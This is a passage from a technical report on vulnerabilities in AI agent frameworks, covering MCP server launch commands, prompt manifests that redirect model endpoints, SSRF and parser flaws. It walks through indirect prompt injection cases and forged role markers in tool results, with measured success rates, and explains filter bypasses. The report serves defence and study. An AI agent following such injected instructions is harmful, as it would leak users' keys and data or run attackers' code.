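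Flowise's maintainers have had to repair the filter repeatedly. GitLab lists version 3.1.0 as the fix for CVE-2026-40933, the flaw that OX reported. OX's advisory lists versions *above* 3.1.0 as affected, probably because of a mistyped sign. Upgrading to 3.1.0 was not enough. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes the official patch as easy to bypass. GitLab's *Flowise has an MCP Security Bypass that Enables RCE* (2026), published in May, reports three more bypasses that attackers can combine to run commands, and links to release 3.1.2. *CVE-2026-69263*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another gap that lasted until version 3.1.3. Flowise had blocked a dangerous option of the package runner, but the runner also reads options from environment variables, and Flowise blocked only four of those variables by name.

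Obsidian also found that the attacker needs no account on the Flowise server. Flowise users share workflows as files, and a workflow can include settings for an MCP server. If an authorized user imports a malicious workflow, the command runs during the import, before the user saves or starts anything. A shared workflow file therefore carries much the same risk as a shared prompt manifest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* reports that self-hosted installations are vulnerable by default, but the managed Flowise Cloud service is not.

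In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, the command came from the agent itself. Windsurf keeps its MCP settings in a file on the user's computer, which the agent could edit. In OX's demonstration, the user visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf requests the same site, it gets different content containing an indirect prompt injection. The agent then adds a STDIO server to the settings file, and Windsurf starts it immediately (CVE-2026-30615). OX calls this a zero-click attack, which is accurate for the last steps because Windsurf doesn't ask for approval, but the user still has to visit the site and copy the prompt.

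OX found similar routes in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those products ask the user for at least one approval before the agent changes the file, so their developers don't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it contains. Cursor had earlier published an advisory about a case similar to Windsurf's. According to Cantina, prompt injection could lead the agent to write a new server entry and so run code. Cursor fixed this by stopping the agent from writing to such files without approval.

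The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance describes a less direct way that a malicious remote server can also launch programs. Some clients use a separate proxy program to start local servers. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the client the address of a login page. If the client opens that address without checking it, the address can run a script inside the client. The script can then steal the client's token for the proxy and tell the proxy to start any program. The guidance requires clients to refuse addresses that can carry scripts and forbids them to open any address through a shell.

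### The dispute over who should check the command

OX Security asked Anthropic, which introduced MCP, to change the SDKs in one of two ways. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or the SDK could require developers to set a flag, such as *allow_unsafe_command_execution*, to acknowledge that the call can run anything. OX also suggests an allowlist of commands inside the SDKs, or a rule that clients start servers only from manifests.

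Anthropic declined, but its exact words are hard to establish. OX reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", described it as a secure default and said that cleaning the input was the developer's job. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record, and the rest is OX's characterization. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes a longer version of the reply, as OX gave it. In that version, Anthropic calls the launch an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and adds that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The quoted sentence doesn't mention developers, so the claim that Anthropic made them responsible rests on OX's paraphrase.

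The protocol's own documents take roughly that position. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the SDK does not defend a client against a malicious server that the client has started, because that server can already run code. Operators who run servers with reduced permissions must enforce the isolation themselves, since the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". Cantina found the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026.

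The blog post also quotes LangChain and FastMCP, a library built on the MCP SDK. LangChain says the application's author is responsible for validating input from untrusted sources. FastMCP says that STDIO starts a subprocess by design and that it does not consider this a vulnerability. These quotations are also second-hand, and the blog's author uses the post to promote his own security gateway. But OX's advisory confirms that both projects rejected its reports, and its general list of reasons for rejections matches the quotations.

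OX lists a third reason some vendors gave, that the commands run inside a sandbox and can't reach other users' data. OX accepts this, but points out that an attacker could still use the sandbox to mine cryptocurrency or hide the origin of network traffic. That would cost the vendor money without exposing its customers' data, so it is a much smaller problem than the one at Langflow.

After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution" but did not change the code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

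"Secure default" is a reasonable description of STDIO if it refers to who can use a server that is already running. The project's guidance recommends STDIO for local servers because only the client that started the server can talk to it. A local server that listens on a network port may be open to other programs on the machine, or even to a web page. OX's complaint is about who can start a server. STDIO offers no protection there, and the function that starts the server can start any program.

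The most detailed reply to OX came from Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of ARMO, a competing security company. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, he argues that developers' tools have run commands from settings files for years. One of his examples is Jupyter, an interactive computing program that many data scientists use. Jupyter reads small JSON files that list a command, its arguments and its environment variables, and then runs the command. The format is almost identical to an MCP entry and dates from about 2015, yet nobody calls it a critical flaw.

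Hirschberg uses the version-control program Git to illustrate the difference between a feature and a vulnerability. Git is designed to run scripts, called hooks, from a particular folder. In 2024 researchers found a vulnerability that let a malicious repository write a script into that folder while a user was copying the repository (CVE-2024-32002). On this view, a flaw exists when outside input reaches a place from which a program runs commands. Hirschberg accepts that OX's individual findings are bugs in the affected products, but he objects to calling the protocol itself the flaw.

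Hirschberg also concedes that people designed all these settings files assuming a human would review them before a tool ran them. But a coding agent that has read a malicious web page can write such a file without anyone reviewing it. He concludes that every such file needs stronger protection, including those unrelated to MCP.

Hirschberg's analogy fits a developer who writes settings for their own machine, and it fits LangChain's adapter when the command is fixed in the application's code. It doesn't excuse Langflow or Letta, where a stranger or a customer could write settings for someone else's computer. Hirschberg doesn't claim that it does, so he and OX agree on more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on whether the SDK's designers should have made these mistakes harder to make.

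None of the proposed remedies would have worked in all the cases:

| Case | An "unsafe" flag in the SDK | A fixed list of servers | The user approves the exact command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Probably not, because the developers would have set the flag to keep the feature | Yes | No, because the attacker is the user |
| Letta | Possibly, if nobody had set the flag for a transport the interface didn't offer | Yes | No, for the same reason |
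| Flowise, command typed in | Probably not | Yes, if the list also fixes the arguments and environment variables | No |
| Flowise, imported workflow | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the question comes before the import runs anything |
| Windsurf | No, because an editor has to start local servers | Only if the agent can't edit the list | Yes |

The flag also has a technical limit, because an SDK function receives a string with no indication of whether the developer wrote it or a user typed it. The SDK would therefore have to require the flag for every STDIO server, including harmless ones, and developers would soon set it by habit. OX's code example uses the flag with a fixed command that starts a local Python file. The flag would still have some value, since a reviewer could search a codebase for it.

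A flag works better when the person who sets it did not write the settings. Under a proposed change to mcpc, a command-line MCP client, a user who connects to all the servers in a settings file at once would see the STDIO entries skipped, with an explanation of how to include them, so the user can look at the file before any command runs.

An allowlist of program names, which OX also proposes for the SDKs, would repeat Flowise's mistake, because many legitimate MCP servers start through the same package runner that was used to bypass Flowise's filter. Cantina's version is safer because the user picks the identifier of an approved server and the platform looks up the whole command. But users can then add only approved servers, and the freedom to add any server is part of the appeal of a product such as Langflow.

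The Flowise case shows that developers can't make a free-form command safe by filtering it. They can still stop accepting free-form commands, so flyingpenguin goes too far in saying the case refutes the argument that developers should be responsible. OX's stronger argument is that many separate teams made the same mistake. Besides its own findings, OX lists five CVEs that other researchers had reported for the same pattern, including one in MCP Inspector and one in the chat application LibreChat. When so many developers misuse a function in the same way, its design is probably part of the cause, even if each application also has a bug of its own.

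### Names, descriptions and schemas from a remote server

A client imports tools from a server by requesting the server's list of tools. This doesn't require starting a program, and a remote server cannot specify one for the client to start. LangChain's MultiServerMCPClient accepts settings for several servers, and its get_tools() method returns their tools as a list, which the application can pass to the model along with its own functions. If the model picks a remote tool, the framework forwards the arguments to the server.

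The small framework llmist registers MCP tools in the same form as its native tools. One advantage, according to llmist's *MCP Security*, is that the developer's existing rules, such as requiring approval before a tool touches files, also apply to remote tools. But the page lists better records of origin as future work, so that logs can show which server handled each call. Without them, an operator who investigates a strange booking can't easily tell whose tool made it.

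The schema deserves as much suspicion as the description. If the hotel-search server adds a required parameter for the traveller's passport number, or for the whole conversation so far, the model has to fill it in to make a valid call, and the data goes to the server. Frameworks often check a call's arguments against the schema, but that check can't catch this problem, because the server wrote the schema. The check would reject a call that left the passport number out. The developer needs a separate rule about which data each server may receive.

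Name collisions are another risk. The model's reply identifies a tool by name, and the framework must match that name to a function. Suppose the travel assistant has its own *book_room* function and a remote server offers a tool with the same name. If the framework stores tools in a dictionary keyed by name and registers the remote tool second, the remote tool replaces the developer's function. A call meant for that function, perhaps with a card number among its arguments, then goes to the remote server. If the framework keeps the first tool instead, the result still depends on the order of registration, which may change from one start to the next. Some model providers may refuse a request with duplicate names, which would at least expose the problem.

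The simplest fix is to reject duplicate tool names. A framework can also prefix each tool's name with a server label, so that *hotels.book_room* and *local.book_room* stay separate. The label has to come from the operator's settings, because a server that sets its own label could use another server's. Neither measure helps when two tools have different names and one tool's description includes an instruction to prefer that tool. Both are valid entries in the registry, and the attack works only if the model follows the instruction. Researchers have measured how often models follow such instructions.

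A list of tools can also change after the developer has approved it. MCP includes a notification, *tools/list_changed*, with which a server tells the client that its tools are different. An honest server needs this, for example to add a tool after the user has logged in. The Model Context Protocol project's guidance describes how an outsider could abuse it when several machines run one service and share a queue of messages:

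1. The client connects to the first machine and receives a session ID.
2. An attacker who has obtained or guessed that ID sends an event to the second machine.
3. The second machine puts the event in the shared queue under the same ID.
4. The first machine takes it from the queue and delivers it to the client as part of the client's own session.

If the event affects which tools the server offers, the client can end up with tools that its user didn't know were active. This can happen even though the server's operator is honest and the client is connected to the right server. The guidance forbids servers to use session IDs as proof of identity and requires them to verify every incoming request. It also recommends storing each session ID with the user's own ID, taken from the login token, so that a guessed session ID is useless by itself. The client can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of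 each tool definition its user approved and asking for approval again when one changes.

Some developers generate tools from an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of a web service, instead of importing them from an MCP server. The generator turns each operation in the document into a tool. If it does this by writing program code, it copies names and descriptions from the document into that code, which can add a risk that a plain import doesn't have. A quotation mark in a description could end the surrounding string early, and the program would then treat the rest of the description as code. The harm occurs when someone runs or imports the generated file, even if no model reads the description. JSON Schema, the format MCP uses for parameters, carries the same risk if a generator turns it into class definitions.

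A generator can avoid this by keeping the document as data. One general function can read the schema at runtime and build the request from it, without producing any code. A generator that must produce code should write each description using the language's own string-quoting function and accept only names that match a narrow pattern. Developers should also review the generated files before running them, as they would any untrusted code.

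### A helper function that became a tool

The third act of registration involves no server. It led to CVE-2026-25592, the flaw in which Semantic Kernel accidentally exposed a download helper. The helper belonged to SessionsPythonPlugin, which lets an agent run Python code in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. The container has its own file system, and code inside it can't access the agent's machine, so the plugin has helper functions that run on that machine and move files into and out of the container.

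In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, developers mark a function as a tool by writing `[KernelFunction]` above it. This is an attribute, a label that other code can read. The framework uses it to offer the function to the model, with a schema based on the function's parameters. The download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, had this label, so the model could fill in its `localFilePath` parameter, which sets where the file goes.

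Microsoft demonstrated the consequences with two tool calls. An injected prompt first made the agent create a script inside the container, where it could do no harm. The prompt then made the agent download the script into the Windows Startup folder, so it ran outside the container the next time a user signed in. Only the second call broke a boundary, because the plugin was meant to run code in the container.

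Files could also be moved in the opposite direction. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload helper accepted any path on the agent's machine, so an injected prompt could copy SSH keys or other credentials into the container. The container's isolation was sound in both cases, but the model could bypass it because it controlled the functions that transferred files in and out.

Removing the attribute was enough to break the attack. The developers also added a path check for programmers' own calls, which resolves the path to its full form before comparing it with a list of permitted folders. Resolving it first matters because a path that steps back up to a parent folder can appear to be inside a permitted folder when it isn't. Microsoft describes the matching protection for uploads as opt-in, so a developer who calls the upload helper should check that it is turned on.

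NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* lists version 1.71.0 of the .NET package Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core as the fixed version. Until they upgrade, users can add a filter that checks the arguments of each upload or download and allows only listed paths. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* lists a different .NET package, Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core, and also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. Microsoft's instructions for this CVE mention only .NET, although its description of the upload flaw also covers Python. Python users are safest with 1.39.4 or later, which Microsoft already recommends because of a separate flaw in the Python package.

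Wiz reports a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592*, a CISA assessment from 9 February 2026, three days after publication, lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". An attacker would still have needed an application that used this plugin and a way to get text into its model's input.

A reviewer checking the download function for errors could easily miss this flaw, because the function did what its name described and the mistake was a one-line label above it. A more reliable check is a test that lists every tool the application offers to the model, including tools from the framework's own plugins, and compares that list with one the developers have approved. The test would fail if a new version of the framework added a tool, intentionally or not.

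## Case reports of outside input that redirects or reshapes the model call

A framework performs provider conversion on every model call, even when the developer has approved all the tools. The conversion has six steps, although some frameworks combine or reorder them. Outside input can influence each step. In the table, "documented" means a maintainer or numbering authority has published an advisory about that kind of failure. "Plausible" means the failure could happen but no such advisory seems to exist.

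| Step | What outside input can influence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the endpoint and credentials | The address, the headers, the model name and therefore which server receives the API key | Documented |
| Map message roles | Text that imitates a role marker, or the role label itself if the application accepts whole messages from users | Shown in experiments, plausible in products |
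| Fetch or encode images and files | The address from which a server downloads a file | Documented, with a recorded attack on a decoy server |
| Translate tool schemas | Parameter names, types and restrictions | Plausible, although one documented parser flaw depends on a missing type |
| Send the request | Headers and redirects | Plausible for the model call |
| Parse the response into tool calls | The text of the model's reply, including tool arguments | Documented |

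### A shared prompt that moves the endpoint

A model client is the object that sends model requests to a web address, called the endpoint. The endpoint is the provider's address unless the client's base URL setting contains another. The client adds the provider's API key to every request, whichever endpoint receives it.

CVE-2026-45134 let a stranger choose the base URL. The flaw was in the LangSmith SDK, the library through which applications use LangChain's LangSmith platform. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' full advisory. In the travel assistant, the attack would work like this:

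1. The developer finds a well-written travel prompt on the public hub and adds a call to pull_prompt() with the publisher's name and the prompt's name.
2. When the assistant starts, the SDK downloads the manifest.
3. The SDK builds the objects that the manifest describes, with the constructor arguments it contains. One of them is a model client whose base URL is the publisher's server.
4. The manifest doesn't need to contain an API key. Model clients commonly read the provider's key from an environment variable when nobody passes one in, so the new client uses the application's own key.
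5. A user asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The client sends the question, the system prompt, the retrieved reviews and the API key to the publisher's server.

The publisher can forward each request to the real provider and pass back the answer, so the assistant may appear to work normally. HTTPS doesn't help, because it protects the connection only as far as the publisher's server.

Research on API routers shows what the operator of a model endpoint can see and change. Developers place these routers between an agent and several model providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router holds every prompt, response, tool input and tool output in plain text while it handles a request. If someone alters a tool call in the reply, the agent runs the altered version, which in a coding agent happens with the developer's authority. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in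 Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found malicious routers in real use, some able to manipulate tool calls or steal secrets. Developers had chosen those routers themselves, so the study is not evidence that anyone exploited the LangSmith flaw. But it makes the flaw's official score, which assumes a low impact on integrity, seem too low for an agent with powerful tools.

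Two optional settings increase the danger. One, *include_model*, lets the SDK also build classes from LangChain's partner packages, which contain the clients for particular providers. The maintainers say this materially increases the risk. They list redirected traffic as an effect of the flaw in general but don't say whether a default pull could build a model client, so leaving the option off may not have made a team's earlier pulls safe.

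The other setting, *secrets_from_env*, works as it does in LangChain's loader. A redirected client exposes the key it normally uses even without this setting, but with it a manifest could probably put any environment variable, such as a database password, into a header of the redirected request, much as Cyata's attack on the LangChain loader did.

In the fixed versions, 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript, developers must set a flag (*dangerously_pull_public_prompt* in Python) to pull a public prompt by owner and name. The maintainers advise developers to set it only after reviewing the prompt's contents, because trusting the publisher's account is not enough.

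This flag is easier to justify than the one OX Security proposed for MCP launch commands. A launch command doesn't show who wrote it, whereas an owner's name in a prompt's identifier shows that the prompt may come from outside. But the advisory describes no new limit on what a manifest may configure, so a developer who sets the flag apparently gets the old behaviour back. A review also covers only the version the developer read. If the application keeps pulling the latest version, the publisher can change the base URL after the review. The application should request the exact version reviewed or keep a local copy of it.

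Prompts from the caller's own organization don't need the flag. The maintainers call this shared responsibility, meaning that the SDK guards against outside publishers and the organization has to protect its own accounts and review its prompts as it would code.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) applies the same advisory to the main langchain package and gives 0.3.30 as the fixed version, so operators have two packages to check. GitLab dates the advisory 13 May 2026, two weeks before the CVE record, so a team watching only CVE records would have learned of the flaw late.

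### AgentSmith, eighteen months earlier

LangChain had already dealt with a similar flaw in 2024, which Noma Security found and named AgentSmith. According to The Hacker News, LangSmith's website had a setting called Proxy Provider that let users test a prompt against any model server compatible with OpenAI's API. An attacker could enter the address of their own server and publish the result on the Prompt Hub as a ready-made agent. When another user clicked "Try It" and typed a message, the conversation went through the attacker's server, along with any attached files and possibly the user's OpenAI API key. If the user cloned the agent into their company's workspace, the proxy setting came with it and the leak continued.

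Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. According to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*, neither company found evidence of exploitation, and LangChain said only people who had used a malicious agent were at risk. A proxy that passes answers back is hard to notice, so victims would have had little reason to report anything, but LangChain could inspect the public agents on its hub for suspicious settings.

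In both cases a shared prompt carried a network address as well as text, and the victim's key went to that address. LangChain could fix AgentSmith on its own servers for everyone at once, but the 2026 flaw required a new version of the SDK, which each affected team has to install. For AgentSmith, LangChain also added a warning for users who clone an agent with a custom proxy, and a banner on the agent's page. These warnings couldn't protect a program that calls pull_prompt(), because it doesn't display that page.

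### Custom endpoints as a supported feature

The maintainers describe custom base URLs, headers and model names in manifests as supported features. A company may use them to send all its model traffic through its own gateway or to run an open model on its own hardware. A colleague who pulls a shared prompt then needs the same address, so removing the base URL setting would break the shared prompt.

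This explains why the setting exists but doesn't justify letting a stranger control it. Two other advisories concern equally legitimate endpoint settings. NVD's *CVE-2024-6587* describes a flaw in version 1.38.10 of LiteLLM, which accepted a base URL from anyone making a chat request and sent the OpenAI API key to that address. Tenable's *CVE-2024-6587* links to a report from GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks, on a surge in SSRF exploitation. The link alone doesn't show that anyone exploited this flaw.

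The second case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read an endpoint from a settings file in a project's repository. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, versions before 2.0.65 read the file and sent requests before asking the user whether to trust the project. Opening a malicious repository could be enough to leak the user's API key. As with Flowise's imported workflows, the program acted before the user could object.

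In all these cases, one party chose the address and another supplied the key. Binding each key to approved hosts would keep the feature and prevent key theft, but the stranger's server would still receive the user's question and the retrieved documents. To prevent that, the application has to take the endpoint from the operator's settings and ignore the one in the manifest.

### Role markers inside ordinary text

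After the framework assigns each message a role, the model server uses a chat template to merge the messages into one sequence of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The template places markers around each message. These markers are special tokens, which ordinary text shouldn't be able to produce.

This can go wrong when the server joins the messages and markers as plain text before converting everything to tokens. If a hotel review contains the characters that spell a marker, the conversion may produce a real special token, which would turn the rest of the review into a new message with whatever role the reviewer chose. The server can prevent this by converting message content separately, so that it can only produce ordinary tokens.

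The model can also mistake a forged marker for a real one. A correctly built server turns a forged marker into several ordinary tokens, which a model could in principle distinguish from a real marker by a simple rule. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that current models are often fooled anyway. They placed forged user messages in tool results and measured how often the model carried out the attacker's task. As a control, they had the user make the same request directly. The tasks came from the workspace part of AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated agent tasks and attacks.

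| Model | Ratio of forged to real | Followed the forged message | Followed the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio is more informative than the raw rate because some of the tasks are obviously malicious, and a model may refuse those even when they come from its own user. The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 comes from a difference of about one percentage point, so the forged message probably worked about as well as a real one. In a second test with harmless tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, the forgery succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

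A real application might resist the attack better, because its tools or framework could escape characters that the attacker inserts into the tool result. The researchers allowed any characters, without escaping, to test the models alone.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, compared plain injected instructions with the same instructions inside forged role markers. Across six open models, plain instructions succeeded in an average of 5.18% of attacks on AgentDojo, and the markers raised that rate to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The effect depended heavily on the model. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between messages. The researchers suggest that forged messages carry more authority when the markers are clear and explicit.

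The evidence is less clear on how much less effective an attack becomes when the forged markers don't become real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues cite a study by Zhan and colleagues that found such look-alikes less effective on four families of open models, but their own results indicate that a carefully made look-alike still works on current models, including closed ones.

Correct role labels may not be enough, even without forged markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to see which role the model assigned to each passage. When the researchers removed every role marker from a conversation, the probes still recovered the correct roles, apparently from the style of the text. When they marked the whole conversation as the user's, including the model's own replies, the probes still assigned roles by style.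 Edelman and colleagues report more mixed results, with some models relying more on markers and others more on content. They also trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist messages that only imitate a user's style, but forged markers still fooled it.

A framework can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by escaping marker-like text in tool results. Chang and colleagues report that the attack still works when the markers are changed slightly, which would be enough to get past a rule-based filter. Edelman and colleagues propose a detector that compares each message's true role with the role a probe finds. The detector needs access to the model's internal state, so whoever runs the model can use it, but a framework that calls the model over the internet can't.

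No published advisory seems to describe a product in which forged markers passed through a chat template as real ones. In the closest documented case, LangChain's loader could turn stored data into a message that appeared to come from the assistant, but the false label arose during deserialization, before conversion began. A simpler problem affects applications that accept a whole message history from the user's browser, where a user could send text already marked as a system message unless the server checks the labels.

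### Addresses that the server fetches

A message history from a browser may also include web addresses, because users can attach an image or document by giving its address instead of the file. Some providers fetch the file themselves, while others need its contents, so the framework downloads it during conversion. Because the application's server makes the request, an unchecked address can lead to server-side request forgery (SSRF).

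Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, didn't check where the addresses of attached files led (CVE-2026-25580). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), a user could attach a file whose address belonged to an internal service, or to the metadata service that gives a cloud server its temporary credentials. Applications were exposed if they used Pydantic AI's web chat interface or its adapters for two chat protocols, or if they accepted message history through their own API. Applications that used only addresses set by the developer were not exposed.

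The provider also affected whether the framework downloaded an attachment. The framework downloaded almost every type of file for Google's models, but only audio and documents for OpenAI's chat models. For Amazon Bedrock, it downloaded images, documents and videos unless they were in Amazon's own storage service. A team that tested image URLs with OpenAI would have seen no request from its own server, and could then have become vulnerable by switching to Bedrock.

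Version 1.56.0 accepts only HTTP and HTTPS URLs, looks up the host before connecting and refuses private addresses. It repeats the check for every redirect. Developers can allow local downloads for a particular file, but the metadata service was supposed to stay blocked even then. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) reports that the blocklist missed the metadata service when an attacker wrote its IPv4 address inside an IPv6 address. Version 1.99.0 fixes this. Only developers who had allowed local downloads for a URL that outsiders could influence were exposed, and the built-in chat integrations don't do this.

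A CISA assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25580* lists exploitation of the original flaw as "none". CISA made the assessment on 9 February 2026, only three days after the date of the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026), so it is weak evidence that the flaw went unexploited.

LangChain's OpenAI integration could fetch a URL without calling a model. The number of tokens in an image depends on its size, so the token-counting function downloaded each image to measure it, unless the message asked for low detail. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-26013, notes that applications may count tokens for logging or budgeting. An application could therefore have made the request even if it never sent the message to the model.

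The LangChain flaw has a severity score of 3.7, compared with 8.6 for the Pydantic AI flaw. The main difference is what the attacker gets back. Pydantic AI downloads a file and gives it to the model, which may then repeat the file's text to the user. LangChain used only the image's dimensions, so an attacker could at most learn from delays and errors whether an internal service existed.

The first patch, in langchain-openai 1.1.9, looked up each image's hostname once to check the address and again to fetch the image. An attacker who controls the hostname can answer the first lookup with a public address and the second with an internal one, a technique known as DNS rebinding. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) lists 1.1.14 as the version that fixes this. For people who can't upgrade Pydantic AI, its maintainers suggest a filter that looks up each host before the framework downloads the file.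 That filter has the same gap, because the older version of Pydantic AI looks up the host again when it downloads. LangChain users who don't need exact counts for images can avoid the download by setting *allow_fetching_images* to false.

Leaving the download to the model server doesn't remove the risk if the application's operator also runs that server. LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving models, had an image loader that fetched any address it received (CVE-2026-33626). OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) lists 0.12.3 as the fixed version. The security company Sysdig recorded an attack on one of its decoy servers (honeypots) 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory. In an eight-minute session, the attacker used the image loader to look for other services on the internal network. The Hacker News (2026) fairly described this as active exploitation, but an attack on a decoy doesn't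 show that any operator lost data.

### Schema translation and sending

Providers support different parts of JSON Schema, so a framework that converts tool schemas to a provider's format may have to drop restrictions that the format can't express. Suppose the travel assistant has a refund tool that accepts at most 100 euros, and the converter drops the limit, so the model never receives it. The framework will still reject a larger refund if it checks the model's arguments against the original schema, but it could let one through if it checks them only against the converted copy. No published advisory seems to describe this error.

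Evidence is similarly lacking for the sending step. If an endpoint answers with a redirect and the client follows it without removing the API key, the key goes to another host. The nearest documented failure is an SSRF flaw in the LangSmith SDK through injected tracing headers (CVE-2026-25528), which appears in a list of advisories kept by the security company Corgea. Tracing data records what an application did and is separate from the model call.

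### Model output that a parser runs as code

A model produces a tool call as text, and software has to find the tool's name and arguments in it. The large providers do this on their own servers. Teams that run open models often use serving software such as vLLM, which has different parsers for different models' formats.

The vLLM parser for Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, converted each tool argument from text to a type such as a number. When the tool's schema gave no type, or one the parser didn't recognize, the parser passed the text to eval(), a Python function that runs text as code. The developers presumably wanted to turn text such as "[1, 2]" into a list, but eval() will run any expression. The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, has a severity score of 8.8. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a server was exposed only if its operator had turned on automatic tool calling and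 selected this parser. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it in August 2025.

The code would run on the model server while the parser was reading the reply, before the framework received the tool call. Requiring user approval for each call in the framework would therefore be too late to stop it.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important but not critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. This is true of someone who sends requests to vLLM directly, but an agent application already has credentials, so someone without any could post a hotel review containing an indirect prompt injection that steers the model into writing the harmful argument. Nobody seems to have reported such an attack, and it would depend on the model reproducing the text exactly.

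The missing type could also come from outside. A remote MCP server supplies the schemas for its own tools, so its operator could omit a parameter's type and use the tool's description to influence the value the model gives that parameter. A framework can block this route by rejecting any parameter whose type it doesn't recognize. The parser should treat a value without a recognized type as plain text, or use a function that reads only literal values such as numbers, strings and lists.

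## Program analysis of tool arguments that reach dangerous functions

It is easy to see in the vLLM parser that a tool argument is passed to eval(). Such calls are harder to find across a whole framework, because the value often enters the program in one file and reaches the dangerous function in another. For *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched LangChain, which then had more than 1,600 Python files, for paths to code execution. Several research groups have since built tools to automate this kind of search, and most of the tools use some form of taint analysis.

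### Following a value from source to sink

Taint analysis starts by marking all data from a source as tainted. It then follows the data through the program. Any value that the program computes from tainted data becomes tainted too. If a step computes *y* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and T is true for tainted values, then

T(*y*) = T(*x*₁) or T(*x*₂) or … or T(*x*ₙ).

The analysis stops treating a value as tainted once the value passes through a sanitizer, a check that makes the data safe. It reports a path when a tainted value reaches a dangerous function, called a sink.

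A simplified hotel search in the travel assistant might look like this:

```
city = arguments["city"]
rule = build_rule("city", city)
check(rule)
hotels = run_rule(rule, all_hotels)
```

The city is tainted because it comes from outside. build_rule() taints the rule by writing the city into its text, and run_rule() is the sink because it executes that text as code. Whether the analysis reports this flow depends on how it treats check() on the third line. If check() is on its list of sanitizers, the analysis reports nothing, even if the check is inadequate. Taint analysis can detect a check but usually can't determine whether it is adequate.

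Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover every branch, including some that never run in practice. Dynamic analysis follows real values through a running program, so the paths it reports did occur, but it misses any path that the testers' inputs didn't trigger.

### Why a model breaks the trail

In ordinary software, text from a hotel review could reach the variable *city* only through a series of assignments and function calls. In the travel assistant, the framework sends the review to a model and later receives a tool call that contains a city, but no line of code connects the review to that city.

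The formula above does not handle that step well. If the analysis treats the model's output as clean, it misses every attack that uses indirect prompt injection. If it treats the output as tainted whenever any of the input was, it marks nearly every tool argument as tainted, because nearly every request contains some outside text.

Similarity between a tool argument and a text the model read is weak evidence that the text influenced the argument. A model can translate, shorten or decode what it reads, so an argument may share no words with the review that caused it. A match can also have several possible sources, since "Lisbon" may appear in the user's question and in twenty reviews. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that reconstructs an agent's actions from its logs, does not accept matching text as evidence that one value influenced another. It accepts only links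 that the agent's software recorded, such as a shared call ID. Labeling data with its origin at runtime can create more of these links.

The function call is also hidden, because the travel assistant's code never calls search_hotels() by name. The model chooses the name and the framework looks it up, so a static analyzer may treat the function as unused. Liu and colleagues had to add rules for such cases. For instance, LangChain's agent object runs a Python tool through a method inherited from another class, and a general-purpose analyzer misses the connection.

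### CVE-2026-26030, a city name inside a Python filter

The best-documented example of such a path is CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels, so it carries over easily to the travel assistant. The agent kept its hotel data in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store and let the model search it by city. From a hotel review, the path runs as follows:

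1. An attacker posts a review that tells the model to search for a "city" whose name is really a piece of code.
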